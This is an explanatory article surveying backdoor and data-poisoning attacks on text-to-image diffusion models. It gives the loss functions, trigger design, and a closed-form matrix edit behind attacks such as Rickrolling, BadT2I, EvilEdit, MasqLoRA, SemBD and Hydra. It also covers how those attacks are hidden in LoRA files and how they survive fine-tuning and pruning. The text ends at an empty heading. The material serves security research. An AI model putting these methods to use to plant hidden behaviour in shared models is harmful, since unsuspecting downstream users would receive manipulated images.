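# Backdoors and manipulation risks in text-to-image generative models

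## What is a backdoor in an image generator?

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only under a condition they chose, usually a particular word or phrase in the prompt. When that condition isn't met, the model generates images normally.

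Security researchers first studied backdoors in classifiers, programs that sort an input into one of a fixed set of labels. A backdoor in a classifier produces a wrong label, which can be serious if the program decides whose face opens a door. An image generator isn't limited to a fixed set of outputs, so a backdoor can make it swap one object for another, add something, impose a style, or return a picture unrelated to the prompt. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares nine attacks on image generators, gives this variety as one reason why findings about classifiers may not apply to image generators.

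### From prompt to picture

Most research on these backdoors concerns latent diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, which Stable Diffusion uses.

The tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. A common word usually stays whole, while an unusual string of characters may be split into single letters. The text encoder then turns each token into a vector of numbers, so a prompt of M tokens becomes a table with M rows. The row for "dog" depends on the words around it as well as the word itself. In Stable Diffusion, the text encoder comes from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

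The denoiser starts from a grid of random numbers. At each step it estimates how much of the grid is noise, and a fixed rule removes part of the estimated noise. Rombach and colleagues give the usual number of steps as 25 to 1,000. The early steps mostly settle the picture's layout and the later ones its detail. The grid is a compressed, or "latent", version of the image. With a compression factor of 8, a picture 512 pixels wide becomes a grid 64 cells wide. After the last step, an image decoder expands the grid into pixels in a single pass.

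The words enter through cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues write as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each region of the grid supplies a query (a row of Q), and each token of the prompt supplies a key and a value (rows of K and V). The product QKᵀ scores every region against every token. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns them into weights that add up to one. Each region then receives a mixture of the values in those proportions, so a region that is becoming fur draws mostly on "dog". The prompt affects the image only through this step. Anyone who changes the vectors that the text encoder produces for a word, or the matrices that turn those vectors into keys and values, therefore changes how that word affects every image.

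Newer generators keep this basic structure but use different components. *SeFi-Image* (2026) takes its text encoder from Qwen3-VL, a large language model that also handles images. Its denoiser is a transformer that first processes text and image in separate streams, then joins them in shared layers. Backdoor research has lagged somewhat behind these changes. Lin and colleagues ran their text-to-image tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older design, so their figures may not apply to a model built like SeFi-Image.

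### What training rewards

The developers of a latent diffusion model train it on a large collection of captioned images, by minimising

L = E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, τ(y))‖²

Here y is the caption and τ(y) is the text encoder's output for it. For each training image x, an image encoder produces a compressed version z. The training program then draws random noise ε and a random step number t, and mixes the compressed image and noise into zₜ = aₜz + sₜε, where the coefficients aₜ and sₜ depend on t and set how much of the image remains. The denoiser ε̂ receives the mixture, the step number and the encoded caption, and predicts the noise. The double bars measure how far the prediction is from the actual noise, and E is the average over images, captions, noise and steps. Training on many examples makes the denoiser good at this prediction. When the noise is heavy, it can predict well only by using regularities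 in what images with a given caption look like.

Some recent systems use a different objective. *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (2026) trains its model with flow matching, in which the network estimates the direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself. This makes little difference to tampering, because either way the model learns whatever regularly goes together in its training pairs, and neither objective contains a term that separates natural caption-image pairs from planted ones.

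### Adapting a finished model

Few people can afford to train an image generator from scratch, but many adapt an existing one by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of images, usually with the same loss.

Personalisation means fine-tuning a model on a handful of photographs. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) used three to five pictures of one subject, such as a particular dog, and captioned them all with a rare identifier followed by the general noun, "a [V] dog". The identifier has to be rare because training would first have to undo the associations an ordinary word already has. Without a safeguard, the model gradually forgets what other dogs look like and draws the one dog whenever a prompt asks for a dog. *DreamBooth* countered this with a second loss term, computed on about a thousand pictures of "a dog" that the original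 model had generated before fine-tuning. Training took about five minutes on a single high-end graphics card. Afterwards, a string of characters makes the model draw the chosen content, while the rest of the model behaves as before. A backdoor has much the same structure, except that the user doesn't know about the string.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes the adaptation small enough to pass around. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models. The original weights W stay frozen, and training produces only a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

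W becomes W + αBA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is far smaller than d or k. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, that means 16,000 numbers instead of a million, but BA can only express fairly simple changes. In image generation, α controls the strength of the change. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that users typically set α between 0 (no effect) and 1 when they generate a picture, and that the files are often between 2 and 200 megabytes. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 million parameters in an ordinary LoRA for Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 860 million in the model it modifies.

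A user can also compute W + αBA once and save the result as a new set of weights. This merging improves speed, as Hu and colleagues note, but it also leaves the next person who downloads the model with no separate add-on to inspect.

### Trigger, target and poison

A backdoor's trigger is whatever activates it, and its target is what the attacker wants to appear in the image. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) describes the typical trigger as a rare token inserted into a prompt. This matches the early attacks, but attacks now use a wider range of triggers. *BlackMirror* (2026) shows a case where the only change is an accented "o" in the word "photo", which a reader will probably miss but the tokenizer encodes differently. Lyu and colleagues use a common adjective in front of a common noun. *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that requires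 two common words in the same prompt, neither of which is supposed to activate the backdoor alone.

The choice of trigger largely decides who will set it off. Nobody is likely to type a rare token by accident, so only the attacker and people the attacker has told will use it. If the trigger is made of common words, ordinary users can set it off while asking for an innocent picture, and they get the attacker's target without knowing that they did anything unusual. Chen and colleagues build one attack of each kind. The "trigger words" in LoRA descriptions on sharing sites such as Civitai are different from triggers in the security sense. They are public, harmless words that call up the LoRA's style or character.

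Data poisoning means adding altered examples to a model's training data. Authors disagree about how it relates to backdoors. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two because backdoor attacks need access to a model's weights, while poisoning needs access only to data. Naseh and colleagues work entirely through altered training data and call the result a backdoor. The second usage seems clearer, since poisoning is a method of attack and a backdoor is one possible result.

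Another is trigger-free manipulation, where the output changes without any special condition in the prompt. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, on pictures showing the same toy in many places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. Afterwards, every image generated from a prompt for a cosy campfire scene contained the toy. Because the captions gave the denoiser nothing to tie the toy to, minimizing the training loss made the model learn the toy as part of what pictures in general look like.

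### The attacker's two aims

An attacker wants the target to appear when the trigger does, and wants everything else to look normal. Lin and colleagues turn this into a formula that covers most published attacks. For triggers in the text, and leaving out some detail, it is

L = a · ‖M′(y⁺) − M(y*)‖² + c · ‖M′(y) − M(y)‖²

M is the clean model, M′ is the tampered one, y is an ordinary prompt, y⁺ is the same prompt with the trigger added, and y* is a prompt that openly describes what the attacker wants. For example, y could be "a dog on a beach" and y* "a cat on a beach". All four runs start from the same noise. The first term is small when M′ produces an image for y⁺ that is close to the one M produces for y*, which Lin and colleagues call specificity. The second term is small when the two models produce similar images for y, which they call utility. a and c set the balance between the two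 terms. If the attacker wants one particular picture, that picture replaces M(y*).

The formula does not account for a risk that Naseh and colleagues point out: a target that appears every time may reveal the backdoor. An attacker who hopes to influence unsuspecting users would therefore make the target appear clearly more often than it does with the clean model, but well under 100% of the time. This concern does not apply when the trigger is a secret key.

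### Five kinds of target

Lin and colleagues sort targets into five types.

| Target | What the triggered image shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed image | One picture chosen in advance, whatever else the prompt contains | The same cat every time |
| Patch | The requested picture with a set pattern in one area or blended over the whole frame | A small image in the top-left corner |
| Added object | The requested picture plus something extra | A dog and a zebra for "a dog" |
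| Replaced object | The requested scene with one thing exchanged | A cat where the dog should be |
| Added style | The requested scene in an imposed look | A black-and-white photograph |

These results are not listed in order of severity. A fixed image is the crudest and the easiest for a user to notice, because it does not follow the prompt. A user can mistake an added object or style for the model's normal output.

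*Tuning Just Enough* (2026) groups attacks differently, by whether they target the whole prompt, an object, the style or an action. Action attacks have no counterpart among the five, since the picture shows the right people and things but they are doing something else. The attack of Naseh and colleagues also fits awkwardly. Their standard example is a prompt about a president writing a letter, which yields a bald president in a red tie. The attack fills in details the prompt left open and keeps everything the prompt specified, which may make it more useful for political purposes than attacks that remove or replace content.

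### How researchers measure success

The attack success rate is the share of images from triggered prompts that show the target. It can depend heavily on who or what judges the images. Lin and colleagues measured the same attack at 37.1% with a standard image classifier and 61.1% with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that can answer questions about pictures.

A backdoor can have a high success rate and still ruin the rest of the picture, so Lin and colleagues also measure preservation, the share of the remaining prompt that still appears in the image. GPT-4o lists the things in the prompt that are unrelated to the target, turns each into a yes-or-no question, and answers the questions from the image. Three yeses out of four give a score of 75%. The measure doesn't apply when the backdoor's target is a fixed image, because nothing else in the prompt is supposed to appear. In that case,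 the benchmark compares the output with the target image pixel by pixel.

The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which papers often multiply by 100. Researchers compute it on clean prompts to check whether the tampered model still follows instructions, and between a triggered image and the target text to check how closely the attack's output matches its target. Scores depend on the test set-up, so only differences within one study are meaningful. The clean model scores about 33 in the tests of Lyu and colleagues and about 22 in those of Naseh and colleagues.

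The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures image quality over a large batch by comparing the statistics of the generated images with those of a reference set. Lower scores are better. Lin and colleagues calculate it on 10,000 images. FID is a weak test for tampering because a model can produce excellent images on average and still produce the wrong ones for a phrase that doesn't appear in the batch's prompts.

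For subtle targets, Naseh and colleagues use the bias rate, the share of all generated images that contain a chosen feature. Comparing the tampered model's rate with a clean model's is essential, because clean models can also produce the feature. In one of their test categories, the tampered model showed the feature in 68.8% of images, but the clean model already showed it in 43.9%.

### Who the attacker might be

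Naseh and colleagues describe four ways to plant a backdoor. An insider at a company that trains models can slip poisoned samples into its training data. The company itself, or the provider of a hosted service, can bias its own product. Someone can fine-tune a public model on altered data and upload the result to a sharing platform. An attacker can also leave poisoned images with captions on the open web, hoping a developer's crawler will collect them.

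These people have very different degrees of control. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to diffusion models, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has the model's weights, code and other internals, and black-box when the attacker can see only the finished images. The uploader has white-box access and can test the backdoor until it works before publishing the model. The web poisoner never touches the model, but Naseh and colleagues assume that this attacker knows what type of model will be trained on the samples, because otherwise the attacker could not test them beforehand. That assumption is more plausible for a public model than for a secret one. The provider controls everything, including whether outsiders can examine the weights. Lyu and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, extend the uploader's case to LoRA files, so the attacker doesn't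 have to persuade anyone to download a whole model.

### What a backdoor is not

A jailbreak also makes an image generator produce something it shouldn't, but the user is the attacker and the model is the one its developers released. Wei and colleagues describe attackers perturbing the prompt or an input image so that unsafe content gets past the safety checker. Backdoors that work as a secret key are similar to jailbreaks, because the person who types the trigger knows about the backdoor and may well want to get around a safety filter. But someone must have altered the model beforehand, and the trigger doesn't work on a clean copy.

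Bias that a model learned by accident is harder to distinguish from a backdoor. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared 8,000 images of 20 occupations, made with four generations of Stable Diffusion, with US labour statistics. The models underrepresented women by 20 to 46 percentage points on average, and SDXL was more skewed than both the older version 1.5 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. This skew could have arisen without anyone intending it. According to research reviewed in *GLEaN* (2026), such biases enter during training, from the image-text pairs that developers gather from the web.

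The presence of a trigger doesn't fully distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary bias, because an accidental bias can also depend on wording. *Newer Is Not Fairer* also found that the share of women changed substantially with the phrasing of the prompt, and more so in later model generations. A backdoor differs in being intentional and somewhat concealed, but neither property is visible in an image. Comparing the model's bias rate with that of a clean version would help, where one exists, but outsiders have no such reference for hosted services. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) measured gender and skin tone in the output of two hosted models, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using prompts that specified neither. *GLEaN* summarizes the result as a strong tendency in both to default to white people, with the two models leaning differently on gender. Such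 an audit can show that a skew exists and how large it is, but not whether anyone introduced it deliberately.

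## How is a backdoor written into a model's weights?

An attacker who has a model's weights can retrain part of the model or overwrite some of the weights directly. Either way, the aim, as in Lin and colleagues' formula, is to make the output for a triggered prompt match the output for the target description and leave the output for every other prompt unchanged. The published attacks mostly differ in where they make that comparison. Some compare the text encoder's output vectors, some the denoiser's noise estimates, and some the keys and values inside cross-attention. Only comparing noise estimates requires running the denoiser, which is slow, and this accounts for much of the difference in computation between attacks.

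### Retraining the text encoder

*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) presented the first attack on a text-to-image model's encoder. The attack alters only Stable Diffusion's CLIP text encoder and leaves the denoiser and image decoder unchanged. In the paper's main example, the prompt asks for boats on a lake, but one Latin "o" is replaced by the Cyrillic letter that looks the same on screen. The tampered model returns pictures of the singer Rick Astley, a reference to the internet prank that gave the paper its title.

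Training starts with two identical copies of the encoder. One stays frozen, and training adjusts the other to make this sum small:

L = d(E(w), E′(w)) + β · d(E(y*), E′(v⁺))

E is the frozen encoder and E′ is the one under attack. w is an ordinary sentence, v⁺ is another ordinary sentence with the trigger inserted, and y* is the target description. d measures the distance between two encoder outputs. The term with w preserves normal behaviour, and the term with v⁺, weighted by β, installs the backdoor. Both terms are averages over many sentences.

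The attacker needs no images, only a collection of English sentences. Training teaches E′ to give any triggered sentence the vectors that E gives the target description. The denoiser still works normally, but it receives the wrong vectors. Struppek and colleagues needed less than two minutes per backdoor. By comparison, they report that an earlier attack on CLIP, by Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis, required retraining the whole network, which took hundreds of GPU hours.

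Struppek and colleagues built two versions of the backdoor. In one, y* is always the same description, so the rest of a triggered prompt has no effect. In the other, y* is the user's own sentence with one word replaced by an attribute the attacker wants, such as a style, and the rest of the request should be preserved. The same training can also be used benignly, to make the encoder stop representing the meaning of a word for nudity by using that word as the "trigger" and something harmless as y*.

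The encoder is also a convenient place to hide a backdoor, because many systems use CLIP's encoder without further training, which might otherwise remove the backdoor.

### Retraining the denoiser

Retraining the encoder can only change the description the denoiser receives, and no description reliably produces an exact logo in an exact corner. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) similarly argued that attacking the encoder gives limited control over the image. Their attack, BadT2I, fine-tunes the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and leaves the encoder unchanged.

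The simplest version adds a patch. The attacker pastes a small picture into the corner of the training images, adds the trigger to their captions, and runs ordinary training. The version that replaces objects is cleverer. To turn dogs into cats, Zhai and colleagues took 250 captioned pictures of cats and 250 of dogs. They added noise to a cat picture and changed its caption so that it mentioned a dog and contained the trigger. Then they trained the tampered denoiser to predict, from this false caption, the same noise that a frozen clean copy predicted from the true one:

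‖ε̂′(z_cat, "a dog…" + trigger) − ε̂(z_cat, "a cat…")‖²

This is the backdoor term again, with noise estimates in place of finished images. The other term uses the dog pictures, on which the tampered denoiser must match the clean copy when the trigger is absent. For styles, the clean copy receives the caption with a phrase such as "watercolor painting" added, and the tampered one receives the same caption with only the trigger added.

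Success rates varied a good deal with the target. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate classifier to judge each kind, and found patches in 88.5% to 98.8% of triggered images, replaced objects in 65.8% (dog to cat) and 73.0% (motorbike to bicycle), and styles in 60.1% to 75.7%. Image quality on ordinary prompts hardly changed, with an FID of 12.97 for the clean model and 12.75 to 13.44 for the tampered ones. The patch backdoor was the quickest to train, taking under two hours on four data-centre graphics cards.

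When the prompt contained the trigger and "puppy", a word that was not in the training captions, the model drew a kitten, so it had learned more than to replace one word with another. Maps of the cross-attention weights showed the trigger acting on the nose, whiskers and ears, where a cat differs from a dog.

Zhai and colleagues also tried a phrase of common words as the trigger. At first, prompts containing only some of the words set off the backdoor. This stopped once they added fragments of the phrase to the ordinary training captions and trained the model to produce normal output for them. Later attacks often use the same method.

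They then continued training the backdoored model on clean data, as a user adapting it would. After 10,000 more steps, the patch still appeared. It vanished quickly only when they put the trigger, in its original position, into the captions of clean images. A user would have to know the trigger to do this.

VillanDiffusion, published the same year by Sheng-Yen Chou, Pin-Yu Chen and Tsung-Yi Ho, extends their earlier attack on diffusion models that take no prompt. Its text-to-image version trains the denoiser to produce one fixed picture for any caption that contains the trigger. The attacker does not need a text description of that picture.

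### Borrowing the tools of personalisation

Both attacks on the denoiser need a fair amount of data or training time. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that personalisation avoids this problem because it needs only a handful of photographs. An attacker only has to supply photographs that don't match the caption. If the caption is "a [V] dog" and the pictures all show one pink backpack, the model learns to draw that backpack when the phrase appears in a prompt. Lin and colleagues needed six images for this attack in their benchmark.

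A personalised backdoor also produces one particular object or face, whereas BadT2I can replace one general category with another, such as dogs with cats. Huang and colleagues point out that a picture of a named political figure, such as a president, is more controversial than a picture of an unspecified person.

Huang and colleagues distinguish two methods, which behave quite differently. Textual Inversion adds a new entry to the tokenizer's vocabulary and learns a vector for it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Prompts without the new entry use only the unchanged parts, so the model treats them normally and the attacker doesn't need the formula's second term. A made-up string in the vocabulary would look odd, so they suggest making the new entry out of ordinary words, such as "beautiful car".

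DreamBooth keeps the existing vocabulary and retrains the denoiser. The phrase "a [V] dog" still contains "dog", which the model already strongly associates with images of dogs. Training links the phrase to the backpack, but the old association remains, so the model sometimes draws the backpack and sometimes an ordinary dog. Huang and colleagues preferred adding a new vocabulary entry, which they found had a higher success rate.

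### Editing the matrices directly

All of these attacks involve some training. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) plants a backdoor without training, using model editing, in which people calculate changes to a few weights to correct or remove something a model has learned. Researchers had already edited the cross-attention matrices of image generators this way, and *EvilEdit* uses the same algebra.

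Let W be either of the two cross-attention matrices that turn a token's vector into its key and its value. If the tampered matrix W* sends the trigger's vector to the place where W sends the target's vector, the denoiser receives the target whenever the prompt contains the trigger. So the attacker looks for the W* that minimises

‖W*·trigger − W·target‖² + λ‖W* − W‖²

The first term is the backdoor term. The second is the sum of the squared changes to the matrix's entries. It is a proxy for preserving normal behaviour, because a matrix that has barely changed should process most words as before. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

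Because both parts are squares, nobody has to search for the answer by training. Setting the derivative to zero gives it directly. When the trigger is a single vector, the solution is

W* = W + W(target − trigger)triggerᵀ / (λ + ‖trigger‖²)

where triggerᵀ is the trigger's vector written as a row. A phrase has several vectors, and the solution then involves inverting a matrix, but the idea is the same.

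A two-dimensional case can be worked by hand. Let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and take trigger = (1, 0), target = (0, 1) and λ = 0.1. Then target − trigger is (−1, 1), and the denominator is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. The overlap of any vector v with the trigger is v's first number, so the formula adds (−1, 1) multiplied by that number and divided by 1.1.

The trigger (1, 0) has overlap 1, so it moves by about 0.91 × (−1, 1) to (0.09, 0.91), very close to the target. The vector (0, 1) has overlap 0 and doesn't move, so a prompt that openly names the target gives the usual result. But (0.7, 0.7), which could represent a word with a meaning partway between the two, has overlap 0.7 and moves to about (0.06, 1.34). Its vector moves because it resembles the trigger, even though the edit wasn't meant to change that word.

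Raising λ to 1 limits the damage, since (0.7, 0.7) then moves only to (0.35, 1.05). But the trigger also moves less, reaching only (0.5, 0.5), so the backdoor works only partly. With this formula, any change that protects the trigger's neighbours also weakens the backdoor.

The problem is worst when the trigger is a phrase. Wang and colleagues use "beautiful cat" as an example, with a gun as the target. The attack can work because the encoder gives "cat" a different vector after "beautiful" than it does elsewhere. But the vectors are similar, so an edit aimed at the phrase could also spoil plain "cat". They therefore added a list of protected words, here "beautiful" and "cat" on their own, and required W* to give exactly the same output for those words as W.

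Protecting some words can also harm others. Suppose the attacker in the worked case requires (0.7, 0.7) to stay where it is and the trigger, (1, 0), to go exactly to the target, (0, 1). The target vector equals (0.7, 0.7)/0.7 − (1, 0), and a matrix preserves such sums, so the edited matrix must send the target to (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0). A request for the target would now produce the trigger's old meaning. Real token vectors are much longer (768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5), which leaves far more room to protect some words without harming others, but how much room remains after many edits is a separate question.

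Wang and colleagues describe an edit that takes one second on a consumer graphics card and changes 2.2% of the model's parameters. They report success rates of up to 100%, and up to 90% after 1,500 steps of further training on all the weights. A follow-up, *REDEditing* (2025), refines how the edit transfers the target's attributes and adds a constraint to keep it from affecting the model's other knowledge.

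### How the attacks compare

Lin and colleagues tested Rickrolling and EvilEdit on the same task, turning "dog" into "cat" in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and used GPT-4o to judge the images. Rickrolling succeeded in 96.8% of cases but preserved only 5.5% of the other content in the prompt. EvilEdit, which took 17 seconds and used no data, succeeded in 61.1% of cases and preserved 85.3% of the other content.

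Rickrolling has a much higher success rate, but its preservation score is low, about what one would expect from the version of the attack that discards the prompt on purpose. Someone who asks for a dog on a skateboard in Paris and gets a picture with neither the skateboard nor Paris will think the model is broken. An attacker who wants the picture to look like a normal response to the prompt would probably choose EvilEdit's 61.1%.

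Two other groups have compared several of these attacks, using them as baselines for new attacks of their own. Lyu and colleagues redirected "car" to a cat, a dog or a plane and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, judge the results. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, also measured how much the tampering altered pictures for harmless prompts, using LPIPS, a score for how different two images look, where 0 means identical.

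| Attack | What the attacker changes | Success, Lyu and colleagues | Success, Chen, Jiang and colleagues | Change to harmless images (LPIPS), Chen, Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | Not tested | 97.6% | 0.18 |
| BadT2I | Denoiser | 75.2% | 53.6% | 0.23 |
| VillanDiffusion | Denoiser | Not tested | 90.8% | 0.67 |
| Personalisation | New token's vector, or denoiser | 82.5% | 74.5% | 0.47 |
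| EvilEdit | Key and value matrices | 98.3% | 100% | 0.19 |

Three groups measured EvilEdit's success rate at 61.1%, 98.3% and 100%. They used different triggers, targets and judges, so a rate from one paper is a poor guide to how well the attack would work in another setting. The ranking of the attacks is more consistent, with EvilEdit first in both columns, followed by personalisation and then BadT2I.

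VillanDiffusion changes harmless images more than any other attack in the table, as measured by LPIPS, yet its FID in the same tests was 24.48, against 24.49 for the clean model. The tampered model's pictures are as good as before on average, but noticeably different for a given prompt. A user wouldn't see this difference without the clean model for comparison.

Attacks that do need training now also require less time and memory. In *STEDiff*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed that when an attacker trains a backdoor into the denoiser, the changes are concentrated in part of the network, and only some of the denoising steps matter for planting it. Focusing training on that part and those steps made injection up to 15.07 times faster and cut graphics memory use by 82%.

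In *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise existing methods for relying on trigger prompts that no person would naturally write. Such prompts are useful only to attackers who type the trigger themselves.

### Hiding a backdoor in a LoRA

MasqLoRA, an attack by Lyu and colleagues, puts the entire backdoor into a LoRA file and uses an everyday phrase as its trigger. In one test, the file is advertised as generating a particular kind of car. The prompt "a car" produces that car, but "a cool car" produces a cat.

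When cat pictures captioned "cool car" were mixed into the training set and a LoRA was trained as usual, the backdoor worked in only 5.4% of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL. The text encoder gives "car" and "cool car" very similar vectors, but the training examples pair them with completely different pictures. A LoRA's low rank makes it hard to separate such similar vectors sharply, so the car and cat examples push its weights in opposite directions and training doesn't converge.

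Lyu and colleagues moved the trigger first. They added a training term that pushes the encoder's vector for the trigger word towards the vector for "cat" and away from the one for "car". This removes the conflict in the denoiser, which can already draw a cat from a vector close to that of "cat". The method is close to what Rickrolling does to the encoder, but within the limits of a LoRA. They also gave the poisoned examples more weight at the early denoising steps, which determine the image's layout.

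With these changes the success rate rose to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL. The LoRA performed slightly worse on clean prompts, with a CLIP score of 31.42 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 32.36 for a LoRA without the backdoor. Pushing harder on the trigger's vector made the plain word "car" start to produce cats too.

Backdoors in style LoRAs were less reliable. Lyu and colleagues used them to produce violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing images, and success ranged from about 75% to 88% depending on the style and the content. Because people often load several LoRAs at once, the team also tested combinations. With four backdoored object LoRAs loaded together, the success rate was still 91.6%, but with four style LoRAs it fell from 81.4% to 65.5%, and image quality declined.

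### Triggers made of meaning

In the worked edit, vectors near the trigger moved along with it. Wang and colleagues tried to suppress that effect, but Chen, Jiang and colleagues based their attack, SemBD, on it. SemBD's trigger is a scene that a user can describe in many ways, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. The prompt "across the yard, a cat gracefully pursued the butterfly" also sets off that backdoor, although "cat" and "butterfly" are the only main words it shares with that description.

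An edit that redirects one phrasing also redirects close paraphrases, because the encoder gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors, and a matrix can't send two nearby vectors to places that are very far apart. Chen, Jiang and colleagues changed the same key and value matrices as EvilEdit, but with a short training run on 11 phrasings of the scene instead of a single calculation. They then asked GPT-5 for 100 new phrasings, all of which triggered the backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

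The hard part is stopping the region from spreading. A prompt that mentions only a cat in a garden should still produce an image of a cat in a garden. The fix is again the one Zhai and colleagues used for phrases. Training includes fragments of the trigger, and the tampered matrices must process them exactly as the clean ones do. Without this, incomplete versions of the scene set off the backdoor 77.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 80.9% on SDXL. With it, the rates were 3.0% and 5.7%.

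Those figures are averages, and the rate varies with which part of the description is missing. On SDXL, descriptions missing only the subject still triggered the backdoor in 37.8% of cases, and those missing only the setting did so in 30.0%. Users could therefore trigger the backdoor by accident and expose it, mostly with prompts very close to the intended scene. Unrelated prompts never triggered it.

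The backdoor was also hard to remove with simple methods. Further training on clean images, whether of all the weights or through a LoRA, left the success rate above 90%. Chen, Jiang and colleagues then deleted 30% of the model's weights, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Deleting 50% stopped it from working but doubled the FID from 23.8 to 47.5, leaving the model of little use.

### Several backdoors in one model

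People who download a model often modify it and upload the result, so a model that many people have modified could pick up more than one backdoor. *Awakening the Hydra* simulates this with eight attackers who tamper, one after another, with the same copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Together they plant 50 to 500 backdoors, each of which turns one everyday object into another when its own trigger is present.

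Most older attacks worked much less well as the number of pairs grew. EvilEdit succeeded in 78.3% of cases with 50 pairs and 25.8% with 500, as judged by people. The model's ordinary output also got much worse. Only 22.4% of images for clean prompts showed what the prompt asked for, and the FID was about 81, compared with 19 for the clean model. Each edit is small, but they all change the same few matrices, and each also affects some nearby inputs. Rickrolling's success rate fell less, from 74.2% to 62.7%, and 80.8% of images for clean prompts still matched the prompt.

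The paper's new attack, Hydra, is designed to keep working despite this crowding. It first searches a list of rare words for triggers whose vectors already lean towards the target and disturb other concepts as little as possible. It then trains the encoder to keep the triggers apart from each other and from normal text, and finally trains the denoiser along with the encoder. Some training examples put a trigger in an unrelated prompt and pair it with the correct picture, so that the trigger works only next to its own object. With 500 pairs, Hydra succeeded 97.5% of the time, and 96.6% of clean prompts produced correct images.

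Some of the baseline figures may be unreliable. EvilEdit's results are identical to the decimal on three different sets of test prompts, which suggests that one measurement was entered three times. VillanDiffusion scored 0.0% even with 50 pairs, but Chen, Jiang and colleagues reported 90.8% for it with a single backdoor. It probably never worked in this set-up, so its score doesn't show that crowding destroyed it. The human judgements also rest on only 100 images per model, each judged by one person. The drop in EvilEdit's results is still large enough to be credible, and the algebra gives a reason for it.

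In a last experiment, five other attacks were run on a model that already contained Hydra's backdoors. Hydra's success rate fell from 98.8% to 89.2%, so a later attack doesn't reliably remove an earlier one. In principle, a shared model could carry backdoors from attackers who don't know about each other.

### Damage to prompts without the trigger

Nearly every paper on these attacks reports that the tampered model behaves normally on clean prompts. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, argue that the usual tests are misdirected. They used the Rickrolling attack to plant a backdoor that makes pictures black and white when the trigger is present. When they asked the tampered model for "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger, it returned a colour photograph.

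To measure this, they wrote 120 prompts that openly ask for black-and-white pictures and 120 matched prompts that ask for a plain photo or image. They then compared the vectors that the clean and tampered encoders produced for each prompt. On average, the vectors for the black-and-white prompts had moved 9.4 times as far as those for the plain prompts. The ratio was 3.2 when the target was a blurry style and 1.5 when it was a dog.

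The images showed the same pattern. The match between picture and prompt, measured with a clean copy of CLIP, fell significantly more for the black-and-white prompts than for the plain ones (p < 0.001). In the worst cases the score fell by about a third. The dog backdoor produced no significant difference overall (p = 0.83), though the worst-affected prompts about dogs did slightly worse than the worst-affected other prompts.

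Chen and Zhu explain this through the two terms of the objective. The backdoor term moves the vectors of every triggered sentence towards those of the target, and the other term keeps the vectors of ordinary sentences unchanged. Sentences that resemble the target lie where the two meet, and the encoder's output changes most sharply there, so small differences in wording produce large differences in the vectors. A style seems to cover a wide region of the encoder's space, since any subject can be black and white, while an object covers a compact one. This would explain the milder effect with dogs.

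Earlier tests missed the problem because they average over general captions, hardly any of which ask for a black-and-white photograph. In the original evaluation of Rickrolling, the average CLIP score dropped only from about 0.30 to 0.28. The side effect might be inconvenient for an attacker, since the users most likely to notice it are those who want the kind of image the backdoor produces.

The damage depends on the method. Chen and Zhu also tried the version of the personalisation attack that only learns a vector for a new token. Scores for black-and-white prompts and plain prompts then barely changed, with a few outliers, which fits Huang and colleagues' argument that the rest of the model is untouched. Chen and Zhu did not examine attacks on the denoiser. The worked edit suggests that changing the key and value matrices should also disturb neighbours, but in that case the trigger's neighbours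 move, while the target's own vector can stay where it was.

### Which models researchers have tested

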